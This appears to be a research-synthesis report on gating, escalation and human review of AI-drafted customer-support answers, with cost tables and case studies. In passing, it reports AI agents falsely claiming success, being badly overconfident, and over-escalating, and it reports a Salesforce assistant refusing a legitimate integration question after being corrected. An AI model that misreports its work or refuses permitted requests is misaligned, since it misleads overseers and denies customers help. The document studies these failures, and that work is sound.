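At the 95% target, the best classifier's coverage fell from 62.1% to 20.7%. No other method exceeded 0.4%. Of 10,000 tickets, the shop would now send 2,070 and review 7,930.

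Even this is a best case, because the researchers chose a new threshold using the graded answers to the new questions. A shop that didn't notice the change would keep its old threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, 95% of the answers the classifier sent were correct on familiar questions, and 88% were correct on the new ones. At that threshold, it would send about 4,700 of every 10,000 answers to the new questions, and about 560 of those sent would be wrong (calculated from the published figures). Without grading, the shop would see only that the assistant had passed more tickets to staff, and might take that for caution.

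The drop has two causes, whose effects can't be separated with these data. The model answered only 65% of the new questions correctly, so the gate had more errors to catch, and the classifier had become somewhat worse at recognising them. Its AUROC fell from 0.88 to 0.83, which is still respectable. The classifier's ranking of answers therefore worsened less than the threshold's performance, and a team that regularly grades new answers can adjust the threshold.

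Accuracy also varied widely across the six collections. At the same threshold, 94% of sent answers were correct on simple questions about a single fact, but only 75% on a collection that often requires comparing or calculating. For a shop, the first kind of question might be "What is your returns address?" and the second "How much of my order can I still return after using the voucher?" A team that checks only the overall average could miss that the gate works badly for one kind of ticket.

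These percentages may not hold for customer support, because the study used one small model and public question sets. In SQuAD the correct answer is always in the passage, whereas a shop's help page may be missing or wrong. A classifier trained on answers graded against an outdated page would learn to approve answers that repeat the page's errors. The test of answers from the model's own knowledge had only 164 questions, too few to show which method was best. The judge was the same small model that wrote the answers, so a stronger judge might do much better. Egen AI, a consulting company that employs both researchers, funded the work, and the code isn't public.

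The ranking of the methods is more credible than the exact numbers. Gupta's test on IT tickets supports that ranking, since a simple classifier trained on past tickets made a workable gate and most language models' scores didn't.

### Do models escalate when they should?

Many companies tell the assistant to transfer a ticket when it is unsure, instead of using a separate gate. The assistant then needs a reasonable estimate of its own accuracy and a sensible threshold for transferring. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju designed their experiments to measure these separately.

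The eight models predicted people's decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether readers found a comment toxic. Each case came with a hint about accuracy, for example that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. A model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which it is equally likely to act on its prediction or escalate the case.

These thresholds ran from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A threshold over 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would escalate more than half the time even if its prediction were certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. The larger of two Qwen models had the higher threshold, at 81% compared with 56%, but the smaller of the two OpenAI models had the higher one. A company that switches to another model from the same supplier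 could therefore send its staff far more or far fewer tickets, even if its instructions stay the same.

The researchers then removed the hint and inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy from how often it escalated. For example, if a model escalated as often as it had when the hint put accuracy at 90%, they took its self-estimate to be 90%. The self-estimate was too high in 201 of 304 combinations of model and case type (66%).

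Averages can also hide errors in a model's estimates of its own accuracy. GPT-5-mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to the actual 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points for some loan applications and overestimated it by 27 for some comments. In support, a model like this could escalate easy delivery questions to a person and confidently answer hard warranty questions, while its overall escalation rate looked about right.

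Telling models that a wrong action was four times as bad as escalating helped some more than others. With that ratio, a model should act only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Qwen3.5-9B hardly improved unless it also reasoned at length. GPT-5-mini made the right choice in 65% of cases at first, 76% when told the ratio, and 87% when it also reasoned for longer. Longer reasoning without the ratio brought it to 73%. The figures with longer reasoning are rough because they come from only 50 cases per condition.

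Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, taught Qwen3.5-9B to calculate when to escalate but not to estimate its own accuracy. After training on worked cost calculations, the model made nearly perfect choices, even on a film-recommendation task it hadn't trained on, when the prompt contained the hint about accuracy. Without the hint, the share of correct choices fell to about 84%. The model did the same calculation with a made-up accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%. The exact number rarely mattered when a mistake cost 20 or 50 times as much as escalating, but when it cost four times as much, the model was right only 48 to 68% of the time, not much better than tossing a coin.

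So the training taught the model how to use an estimate of its accuracy, but not how to produce one. Support tickets don't include that estimate. The company could supply it by grading past answers to each type of question and putting the percentage that were correct, such as 91%, in the prompt. It could also have ordinary software check whether that figure exceeds a threshold such as 95%, which requires no training.

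None of these tasks involved customer support, and each had two possible answers. A support assistant can also ask the customer a question, which is often better than answering or escalating.

### Do stronger models give better scores?

Stronger models make fewer mistakes, so a gate has less to catch. Whether their scores are also more reliable depends on the model.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state their confidence. They used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Guessing at random among four options and honestly stating 25% gives 0.1875. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103, about the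 same as a human volunteer with internet access and a minute per question. Five of the 15 models did worse than the honest guesser.

Within each family, larger models generally did better than smaller ones released at the same time. Newer models didn't always beat older ones, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newest in the test, had the worst score, 0.367. This matters for support, where a company may well choose a small, fast model to save money. Some of the larger models' advantage comes from answering more questions correctly, because the Brier score rewards both accuracy and well-calibrated confidence.

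Sánchez's test is closer to support work, since the models had to find answers in a folder of documents. The documents were invented financial records, and each model answered the 41 questions three times. When the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of at least 90 for all 123 answers, but 83% were right. A gate set at 90 would have sent all 123, including the 21 wrong answers.

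Anthropic's Fable 5 did much better. It stated a confidence of at least 90 for 97 of 123 answers, and 95% of those were correct, compared with 69% of the other 26. A gate that relied only on stated confidence would therefore have covered 79% of Fable 5's answers at about 95% accuracy, but none of the answers from Alves and Vermeersch's small model. When Sánchez added irrelevant documents to the folder, which made it more like a company's real document store, the accuracy of the answers that Fable 5 rated 90 or more fell to 89%.

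The sample is small, and the automatic grader sometimes marked a correct answer wrong because of its format, such as "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", so both models were probably somewhat more accurate than these figures show. Still, the difference between them is large enough to matter. Stated confidence can be a useful score with one leading model and nearly useless with another. A company can find out how useful it is with its own model by grading a sample of that model's answers.

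Overconfidence seems to be worse when a model must complete a task in several steps. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports that some AI agents predicted a 77% chance of success on tasks where they succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than estimates made by reviewing the finished work, though the difference was not always significant. Telling the model to look for bugs gave the best calibration, which suggests that a model judging support answers should be told to look for errors rather than to decide whether the answer looks right. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026), GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five sets of tasks, with a calibration error between 0.24 and 0.66.

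Agreement among repeated runs often works better for such tasks. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) found that it detected failures better than stated confidence did for Claude, GPT-5 and Llama. Stated confidence was close to guessing, but even agreement reached an AUROC of only about 0.65 for Claude. *GraphACM* (2026) tested newer models on different tasks and reported an average AUROC of 0.81 for the similarity of a model's actions across ten runs, and 0.77 for stated confidence. Stated confidence may be the better choice here because it needs only one question instead of ten runs. Agreement was least informative in a simulated online shop, where failed attempts often followed much the same steps each time.

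### Scores in customer support

The most relevant tests use tau2-bench, the simulated customer-service tasks in which Advani found false claims of success. The results are worse than on reading questions. Oh and colleagues tested token probabilities and stated confidence with GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2.5 on the retail and telecommunications tasks. The AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.69, so in some cases these measures ranked failures slightly above successes.

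One result suggests a simpler approach, which is to use the kind of request to decide which answers people review. For Kimi-K2.5, the kind of request was far more useful than any score the model gave. The model succeeded in 97% of the telecommunications tasks and 45% of the retail tasks, and within retail its scores were no better than guessing. If a company had ignored the scores, let the assistant handle the telecommunications requests and had people review the retail ones, 97% of the unreviewed work would have been successful.

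*Beyond Single-Turn Confidence* (Bouchard and Chauhan, 2026) compared more methods on the same benchmark and one other, using five mostly small models. Measuring agreement among four runs often worked best, especially when the method compared the sets of actions the assistant took or used another model to judge whether two runs had reached the same result. Among the methods that need little extra computation, asking the model to assess its own conversation was the best in most cases. Token probabilities gave inconsistent results. One version had an AUROC of 0.73 for one model on telecommunications tasks and 0.30 for another on airline tasks, which is worse than assigning scores at random. No method was reliable for every model and kind of task, and the margins of error were often wide.

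Training a classifier on a company's own tickets might do better, but it requires trustworthy grades. *MM-tau-p$^2$* (2026) reports that grades from models can be inconsistent. In some telecommunications tasks, the assistant correctly found that the customer's SIM card was locked and transferred the customer to a person because it could not unlock the card. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, acting as judges, sometimes counted this as a success and sometimes as a failure, even for similar conversations with identical instructions. A classifier trained on such grades would learn partly from noise, especially on difficult tickets, where a transfer is more often the right answer.

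Systems built specifically to decide who should handle a request do better. In *Helping Customers in Distress*, over 90% of the assistant's transfers to a person were necessary, and it transferred over 90% of the customers who needed a person. Up to one in ten customers who needed a person would still not get one. These results appear to come from invented scenarios, and real customers may describe their problems less clearly.

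At Alibaba, the AI's own judgement played only a limited part. The company sorted chats by type and let the AI handle only standard requests, which made up less than 10% of the total. A separate program monitored each chat the AI handled for signs of failure, and a named worker could take over at any time. Wang and colleagues measured what happened after a chat was escalated, so their results don't show how many failing chats the program missed.

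An engineer writing for freeCodeCamp argues that the model that writes the answer shouldn't decide whether to escalate. A customer can write "this is a routine question" in a ticket about fraud, an update to the model can change its decisions overnight, and a model that has to both decide and answer tends to answer rather than escalate. In the engineer's system, a first step labels risks such as a stolen card, and an ordinary program then applies fixed rules before the model drafts anything. Two AI judges check the less certain drafts against the documents. If their scores differ by more than 0.25, a third judge decides.

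The system came ninth of 1,349 entries in a programming competition, but accuracy was its weakest point. The engineer blames the thresholds, which came from only ten labelled tickets. Even ten correct answers in a row are compatible with an error rate of 26%. For the next attempt, the engineer advises labelling 30 to 50 tickets by hand before writing the code that tunes the system. That would be enough to reveal a gate that doesn't work, but not to show that 95% of its answers are right.

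## How many mistakes does a human reviewer catch?

Sending doubtful answers to a human reviewer only helps if the reviewer notices the mistakes. Suppose the draft for the customer with the late parcel reads "We refunded your $45 on Tuesday." The reviewer can see at a glance that the sentence is polite and answers the question, but has to open the payment record to find out whether it is true. If the reviewer approves the draft without checking, the ticket looks the same as if they had checked.

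The cost rule depends on *d*, the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer catches. In experiments with AI-written drafts, *d* has ranged from about a quarter to almost nine tenths. The tasks differed a lot and few involved customer support, so a shop can't take its own figure from the literature. But the experiments do suggest what makes reviewers catch more or fewer mistakes.

### Why people approve wrong answers

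Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when the available evidence contradicts it. Aviation researchers described it first, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) explains one way to measure it, which is to count the cases where a person starts with the right answer, sees a wrong suggestion and switches. This separates the machine's influence from ignorance. For example, a support agent who knows that the shop accepts returns for 14 days but approves a draft that promises 30 shows automation bias, while a new colleague who approves the same draft may not know the rule.

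The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in a labelling task. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra work or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

People also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues first examined it in 2005 with a visual search task. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the trials contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later studies found the effect in trained radiologists and airport security staff. Mind wandering may explain much of it. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and concluded that it was the main reason they missed rare targets (*Low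 prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

Reading a support draft is not much like looking for a weapon in an X-ray image, so the 30% figure doesn't carry over. But if reviewers of support drafts also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rarer, a better assistant will make them less reliable. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong and the reviewer misses 30% of them, so 30 errors get through. A new model then reduces the wrong drafts to ten, and the reviewer, who now rarely sees one, misses 60%. Only six errors get through, which is good for customers, but the reviewer catches four errors instead of 70 for the same amount of work.

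### Experiments with AI-written drafts

Researchers from MedStar Health, Georgetown University and the Naval Research Laboratory asked 20 primary care doctors to review and edit 18 AI-written replies to patients' messages, four of which contained a serious error, such as outdated vaccination advice. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports that at least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and only one doctor caught all four. Five of the 20 noticed that a child described as having a stomach bug showed signs of a dangerous complication of diabetes. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

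Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent each faulty reply unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least four doctors per reply must have edited it and still left the error in. A support manager who took edits as proof of careful reading would be wrong about these doctors.

This task is close to support work, because the doctors were reading plausible draft replies to people's questions. The main difference is that recognising two of the errors required a diagnosis. Most support errors are easier to recognise if the reviewer looks up the policy, but a reviewer in a hurry may not.

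Reviewers did much better in a study of workplace questions. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) had 34 employees of a large company correct AI answers to questions about topics such as parental leave and hotel bookings. Each person handled eight drafts, half of them wrong, with the relevant company document on screen. When the draft was wrong, they used some of the AI's text in 13% of their answers, so they rejected it about 87% of the time. When the draft was right, they used some of the text in 92% of their answers.

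The conditions were unusually good for catching mistakes. Half of the drafts were wrong, and the instructions warned people to check the AI's text against the document. The drafts also came from Flan-T5, an old model whose mistakes may be easier to spot than a current model's.

Rejecting a bad draft didn't guarantee a good answer either. The researchers graded each answer on six yes-or-no questions, and the average score fell from 5.8 to 4.3 when the draft was wrong. Some people kept the false sentence and added the correct one after it. One told an employee they could of course use the company credit card for a private hotel stay, then told them to pay with their personal card. A customer who reads only the first line of such a reply gets the wrong answer even though a person reviewed it.

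Programmers also miss errors that look harmless. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent whose work sometimes contained defects that caused no visible failure. When they missed these defects, they were often highly confident, because they had made generic checks that could not have exposed them. A support reviewer would do the same by checking a refund reply only for spelling and tone.

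Two reviews give reason for caution about these findings. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) observes that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The evidence for the bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something like their real job, perhaps because the paid online volunteers in other studies had little reason to check carefully. The concern is fair, but the 20 doctors were experts reviewing the kind of message they answer at work.

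### Experience, sources and time

Experienced reviewers catch more AI mistakes, but not enough to be relied on. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The suggestions were categories, not written answers, and the researchers had made the first ten correct to build trust. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* reports a small test of AI-written hospital notes in which one draft recorded a splint that nobody had applied. Five of six doctors removed it, and the least experienced left it in.

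Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomized trial from the summer of 2025, 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. The group whose suggestions contained planted errors in three of the cases scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnosis than the group with error-free suggestions. The doctors had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, far more than a support reviewer gets.

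Showing the source next to the answer is a popular remedy, but the evidence for it is mixed. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 doctors answer questions about skin disease, then showed them an AI's answer with citations and let them change their minds. The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. When a doctor was right at first and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer in 65% of cases. This figure was 92% when the doctor thought no citation supported the AI's answer, and 35% when the doctor thought at least one did.

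The last two percentages are based on only 48 decisions, and doctors already persuaded by the AI may have judged its citations generously. The result still matters for a shop with an outdated help page, because the quoted page will seem to support the wrong answer.

Other kinds of explanation have done no better. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate. Visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a clearer display of an AI agent's assumptions. People found errors faster and felt more confident but were not meaningfully more accurate.

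It is uncertain whether a heavier workload makes reviewers trust AI drafts too readily. *Stuck on Suggestions* finds the research on time pressure contradictory and suggests that the effect may depend on the task. Proper review does take time. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that AI drafts saved clinicians about 20 seconds per reply, or 7%, which implies that a reply takes nearly five minutes. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health workers used only 19.4% of the drafts, and the unused ones added to their reading. A call-centre employee in *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025) said of editing the AI's text, "I might've done it faster by just typing it myself".

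Averages also hide large differences between employees. Alibaba's customer service workers used 28.7% of the AI suggestions they were given, but *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes some of the workers as "always-followers" and others as "never-takers". An always-follower who reviewed AI answers would catch no mistakes, and the team's average approval rate might still look normal.

### A day at 60 drafts an hour

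Suppose a reviewer reads 60 drafts an hour, 3% of the drafts are wrong, and the reviewer catches half of the wrong ones. In eight hours without a break, the reviewer reads 480 drafts, of which 14.4 are wrong on average. The reviewer catches 7.2 of these and misses the other 7.2, which go to customers. At $40 an hour, the review costs $320 a day, or about $44 for each error caught. That is worth paying to prevent wrongly refused refunds that cost $80 each, but not wrong delivery days that cost $10 each.

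Now suppose a gate sends only the most doubtful fifth of the drafts to the reviewer, and this fifth contains 70% of the errors. The reviewer gets 96 drafts, and about one in ten is wrong instead of one in 33. The reviewer can keep to one minute per draft and finish in just over an hour and a half, or spend five minutes on each and take the whole day. The table assumes that the extra time raises the share of errors caught from 50% to 80%.

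| | All drafts, 1 minute each | Doubtful drafts, 1 minute each | Doubtful drafts, 5 minutes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts read | 480 | 96 | 96 |
| Wrong drafts among them | 14.4 | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Errors caught | 7.2 | 5.0 | 8.1 |
| Errors that reach customers | 7.2 | 9.4 | 6.3 |
| Cost of the reviewer's time | $320 | $64 | $320 |
| Cost per error caught | $44 | $13 | $40 |

Sending only the doubtful drafts to the reviewer, at the old pace, makes each caught error much cheaper, but two more errors a day reach customers than when the reviewer reads every draft. To catch as many errors as a review of every draft, the reviewer has to catch at least 71% of the errors in the doubtful ones. Slowing down to five minutes per draft costs another $256 and catches three more errors, or about $85 for each. A shop could therefore reserve the slower review for tickets where a mistake would cost more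 than $85.

Reviewers may catch more mistakes if they read more slowly. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked drafts against company accounts and could look up a limited number of lines. It caught 32% of planted errors with one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. A person with five minutes can also check more than a person with one minute, if they use the extra time to check.

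Making errors more common probably also helps reviewers catch them, but one in ten is still fairly rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed data in which students looking for cancerous cells missed 51% of them when a tenth of the images showed one.

With routing, the 4.3 errors outside the doubtful fifth go straight to customers, however attentive the reviewers are. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the same trade-off for SNAP, the American food assistance programme. When reviewers looked only at the cases an AI had flagged, 17 to 21 jurisdictions reached the target, depending on how many of the detectable errors the AI found. When ordinary review of unflagged cases continued as well, 25 to 27 reached it.

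### Who gets the blame

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, has made the best-known case against relying on human review. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green argues that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, so the policies create a false sense of security and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for a faulty system because a human was formally in charge. Green told the Financial Times that the overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (reported in Hindi, 2025, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*).

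Green writes about governments, but the argument also applies to the reviewer who checks 480 drafts a day. Even when working as well as anyone could expect, the reviewer approves about seven wrong answers daily. If one of them causes a customer to lose a warranty claim, the manager can look up who clicked "approve", and the software vendor can point out that a human made the final decision. The reviewer may get a warning, but will still approve about seven wrong answers the next day.

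Review can still be useful despite this critique. Catching half of the errors is worth a lot when mistakes are expensive, and some reviewers do much better. *For the record* reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes written by speech recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were common in those notes, and the reviewers expected them. Green proposes that an agency should have evidence that its form of oversight works before it adopts the algorithm. A shop that has measured *d* has such evidence, and it also knows how many missed errors are the fault of the process rather than the employee.

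### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The obvious way to measure *d* is to plant errors: the shop inserts drafts it knows are wrong, blocks them from reaching customers, and counts how many the reviewer rejects. Adding five a day to 480 real drafts would raise the error rate only from 3% to 4%. After 12 working days the shop would have 60 results, enough to estimate a catch rate of 50% to within about 13 percentage points. The planted drafts should include answers that leave something out, or the estimate will be too high.

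Planted errors may also improve attention, if reviewers learn each time whether they were right. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven early attempts to reduce the low-prevalence effect. The only one that worked was mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms. Epping and colleagues got a similar result from 290 people who labelled cell images for prizes. When half of the test images with feedback were cancerous, instead of a fifth, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the real images but raised more false alarms. Neither test involved text. In support, a false alarm means that an employee rewrites a correct answer, which is usually a minor problem.

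Having reviewers read the source or write their own answer before they see the draft may matter less than people assume. In the test closest to support, Ashktorab and colleagues tried both, and neither significantly reduced the harm from wrong drafts. One participant first wrote that they didn't have the information, then saw the AI's invented answer and used it. The study had only 34 participants, so it could have missed a modest benefit. In medicine, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) compared doctors who saw the AI's opinion first with doctors who saw it second, and *AI Consilium* notes that both groups did better than doctors without AI.

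There is better evidence for warnings on individual answers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors worked on six cases with ChatGPT's suggestions, three of which were deliberately wrong. Half of the doctors also saw the model's general accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other models. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the rest, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. Because they saw both cues together, the trial doesn't show how much each one helped. Showing general accuracy could also make reviewers check less. When Lijo told the AI reviewer that only 3% of drafts were wrong, although 30% were, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft. A support team that copies the idea should probably mark doubtful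 answers without showing reviewers the assistant's average accuracy.

Limits on review volume are so far only a recommendation. Forcing people to respond more slowly was one of the fixes that failed in visual search, which makes sense if they aren't paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating reviewers between tasks, choosing people with the expertise to judge the output, and watching for review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. These are reasonable precautions, and the last is easy because most support software already records review times.

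Reviewers also have a good reason to approve an answer if they need a supervisor's permission to hold it back, or if rewriting it would make them miss a daily target. No experiment described here changed reviewers' authority to reject answers, but the one with 2,784 people suggests that rejecting a draft should take no more clicks than approving it.

If a second reader also catches half of the errors they see, the pair catches 75%, but the extra 3.6 errors a day cost nearly $90 each to catch. That would be reasonable for account access, where a mistake costs $2,000. The 75% figure assumes that the two readers miss errors independently, which is optimistic if they learned the rules from the same page. In visual search, having two people search together also failed.

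The rule for combining reviewers' opinions also affects how many errors they catch. Epping and colleagues found that when most individuals miss an error, a majority vote can be worse than a single reader. Three independent readers who each catch 35% of errors will catch only 28% by majority vote. If one objection is enough to stop the draft, they will catch 73% but also raise more false alarms.

The second reader could also be another AI model. *One note in three* (2026) cites a vendor's study in which clinicians found errors in 6.2% of AI-written medical notes, while the vendor's automated reviewer found them in 24.4% of the same notes. The vendor has a stake in that comparison. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), AI reviewers were good at telling a correct note from one with false or altered content, but little better than chance when the flawed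 note left something out.

The model detected omissions better when it first listed the facts the note should contain and then looked for each one. Even then, the more sensitive of two versions caught only 37% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6% of the complete ones. Fox and colleagues didn't test the method on human reviewers, but a shop could easily try it. For the customer who wants to return a coat, the list would include the 14-day deadline, and the reviewer would have to look for it in the draft.

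## How can a team stop reviewing every answer and still notice errors?

Reviewing drafts shows a shop what its assistant gets wrong. If reviewers approve nearly every draft about delivery dates, the shop will want to stop paying for that review. Once those answers go out automatically, the shop will find out about errors only if staff check some answers afterwards or customers complain.

### From suggestions to automation at T-Tech

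T-Tech, the company behind the referral assistant, has given one of the most detailed accounts of such a change. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows*, which Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues published in April 2026, describes a separate system that works inside the software T-Tech's operators use. The system can open a procedure, fill in a form, write to the customer, transfer the chat or close it. T-Tech introduces it in stages, and a new kind of request reaches partial automation within about two weeks.

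During the logging stage, the software records what operators see and do, typically for a week, while the AI takes no action. The team trains a small language model to predict the operator's next step. The trained model predicted the exact step 65% of the time, compared with 33% for Gemini 3 Pro, the best general model the team tested, using instructions alone.

In the copilot stage, the model proposes steps to an operator. It can switch screens by itself, but the operator must approve anything that affects the customer, such as sending a message or ending the session. When operators reject a proposal, the software records what they did instead.

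The team then uses these decisions to train a second model, the critic, which estimates the probability that an operator would accept a proposed step. Steps that score at or above a threshold go ahead without approval, and an operator handles the rest. The team sets the threshold so that operators would accept, for example, at least 90% of the steps that pass. A person still checks each session before it closes and can finish missed work or repair a mistake, but the customer may already have read a wrong message by then.

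In the last stage, T-Tech removes the check at closing where the results are good enough. The critic is far from perfect. In an offline test, its precision, a measure of how often its approvals match the operators' decisions, was 74.7%, compared with 70.8% for the first model's own confidence.

### What an operator's rejection means

Operators accepted 84.8% of the closings the model proposed but only 50.8% of the messages. An operator can reject a correct message because they prefer a different wording, so this gap may overstate how much safer it is to automate closing tickets than writing messages.

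Borovkov and colleagues collected 9,370 cases in which operators rejected a model's suggestion over four days, sorted them into seven groups and had annotators read 100 from each. They estimate that 37.2% of the rejections reflected the operator's preference or an optional step, such as softening a sentence or opening one more tab before closing. Another 43.2% were the model's errors. In 6.9%, the model lacked something it needed, such as the ability to see a customer's photo, and the rest fitted no clear category. If the same share of rejected messages was acceptable, about 69% of all proposed messages would have been acceptable.

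Rejected closings are more worrying. In a fifth of all rejections, the model proposed closing the session and the operator carried on working. Some of these operators were only making an optional check, but the annotators also found cases where the model proposed closing before a required step was complete. A team that wants to automate closing because of its 84.8% acceptance rate should first find out what happened in the other 15.2% of cases.

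A simple way to get better information is to ask operators why they used or rejected a suggestion. Airbnb's operators record these reasons and point out missing knowledge, according to *Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). A shop that did the same could count "wrong refund date" as an error but not "I'd have said it more warmly".

### What the T-Tech trials measured

T-Tech tested the system in three randomized trials.

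| Change tested | Customers per group | Days | Operator time per customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| From operators alone to gated automation | 15,500 | 7 | 227 to 139 seconds (−39%) |
| From a scripted chatbot to gated automation | 77,000 | 32 | 125 to 105 seconds (−16%) |
| From gated automation with a human check at closing to the same system without it | 17,000 | 7 | 188 to 150 seconds (−20%) |

With full automation switched on, the system completed 45% of sessions without an operator. The paper gives the last reduction in the table as 25%, but its own times, 187.66 and 150.13 seconds, give 20%. (Dividing the saving by the shorter time gives 25%.)

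Trained evaluators, three per chat, also graded 400 random chats a day from 0 to 100, without knowing how the company had handled each one. Borovkov and colleagues found no significant difference in correctness in any of the trials.

This is good evidence against a large drop in quality, but it doesn't prove that quality stayed the same. The team chose 400 chats to measure a day's average to within about three points. If each group had its own 400 chats a day for a week, the margin of error on the difference between two groups would be about 1.6 points. If removing the check at closing turned one perfect session in 200 into a complete failure, the average would fall by half a point, and the trial would probably miss it.

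An increase that small could still cancel the savings. The check takes 37.5 seconds per customer, or about $0.42 at $40 an hour. If a mistake costs $80, the check pays for itself when it prevents one mistake for every 190 customers. The trial therefore couldn't show whether dropping the check was worthwhile when mistakes are expensive.

The average score also mixes serious errors with trivial ones, because evaluators deduct points for bad grammar and dry phrasing as well as for misinformation. An AI that misinforms more customers could keep the same average by making fewer grammatical errors. A shop that copies this design should count serious errors separately.

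The 45% also calls for some caution because it includes any customers who gave up. If a session is waiting for the customer and times out without a reply, T-Tech counts it as automated, and a later message starts a new session.

It is also unclear whether the system could message customers without a person's approval. Borovkov and colleagues write in their ethics statement that sending a message requires explicit human approval, but they describe the system in the last stage as sending messages that the critic approves. It is hard to see how it could have finished 45% of sessions alone if a person had to approve each message.

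### Starting with a small share of customers

T-Tech limited what the AI could do at each stage, but a company can also limit how many customers the AI serves. Salesforce's *When AI Agents Join the Customer Support Team* (2025) describes how the company introduced its own assistant, Agentforce, on its help site in autumn 2024. In the first week, only 10% of logged-in users could try it. Bernard Slowey, who led the project, told VentureBeat there were about 126 conversations, so the team could read every one.

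Some of the assistant's errors would have been hard to predict. When customers wanted help with their "live chat" or mentioned the product "Digital Engagement", it treated the message as a request for a person. Asked about a recent software update, it cited release notes from 2018. It also recommended a competitor's product to a customer. After the team told it not to discuss competitors, it refused to explain how to connect Microsoft Teams. Because a correction can cause a new error in this way, a team should keep reading conversations after making one.

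A few weeks after the launch, chief executive Marc Benioff told the team that it was being too conservative, and the rollout sped up. Salesforce says mistakes were rare by then. But even if all 126 conversations in a week had been free of errors, the team could only have concluded that the error rate was probably below 2.4%. Salesforce also sells Agentforce, so it had a commercial reason to hurry.

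At Nubank, Gupta and colleagues started even smaller, launching each new version of the card assistant to 1% of traffic and expanding only the promising ones. *Screen Before You Serve* (Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) explains that the bank now tests versions on simulated customers first. One program plays the customer and another invents the results of each lookup, so a bad version can fail without misleading a real customer.

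To check whether the simulations were realistic, Alcobaça and colleagues compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each of four versions already in use. An automated judge's failure scores for the simulated and real conversations were highly correlated across the versions. Four versions are too few to establish how reliable the simulations are, and simulations can't reveal faults in the real delivery system because they never connect to it. They are still an easy way to rule out bad configurations. The bank screened 29 configurations in more than 16,000 simulated conversations, then tested the best one on real customers.

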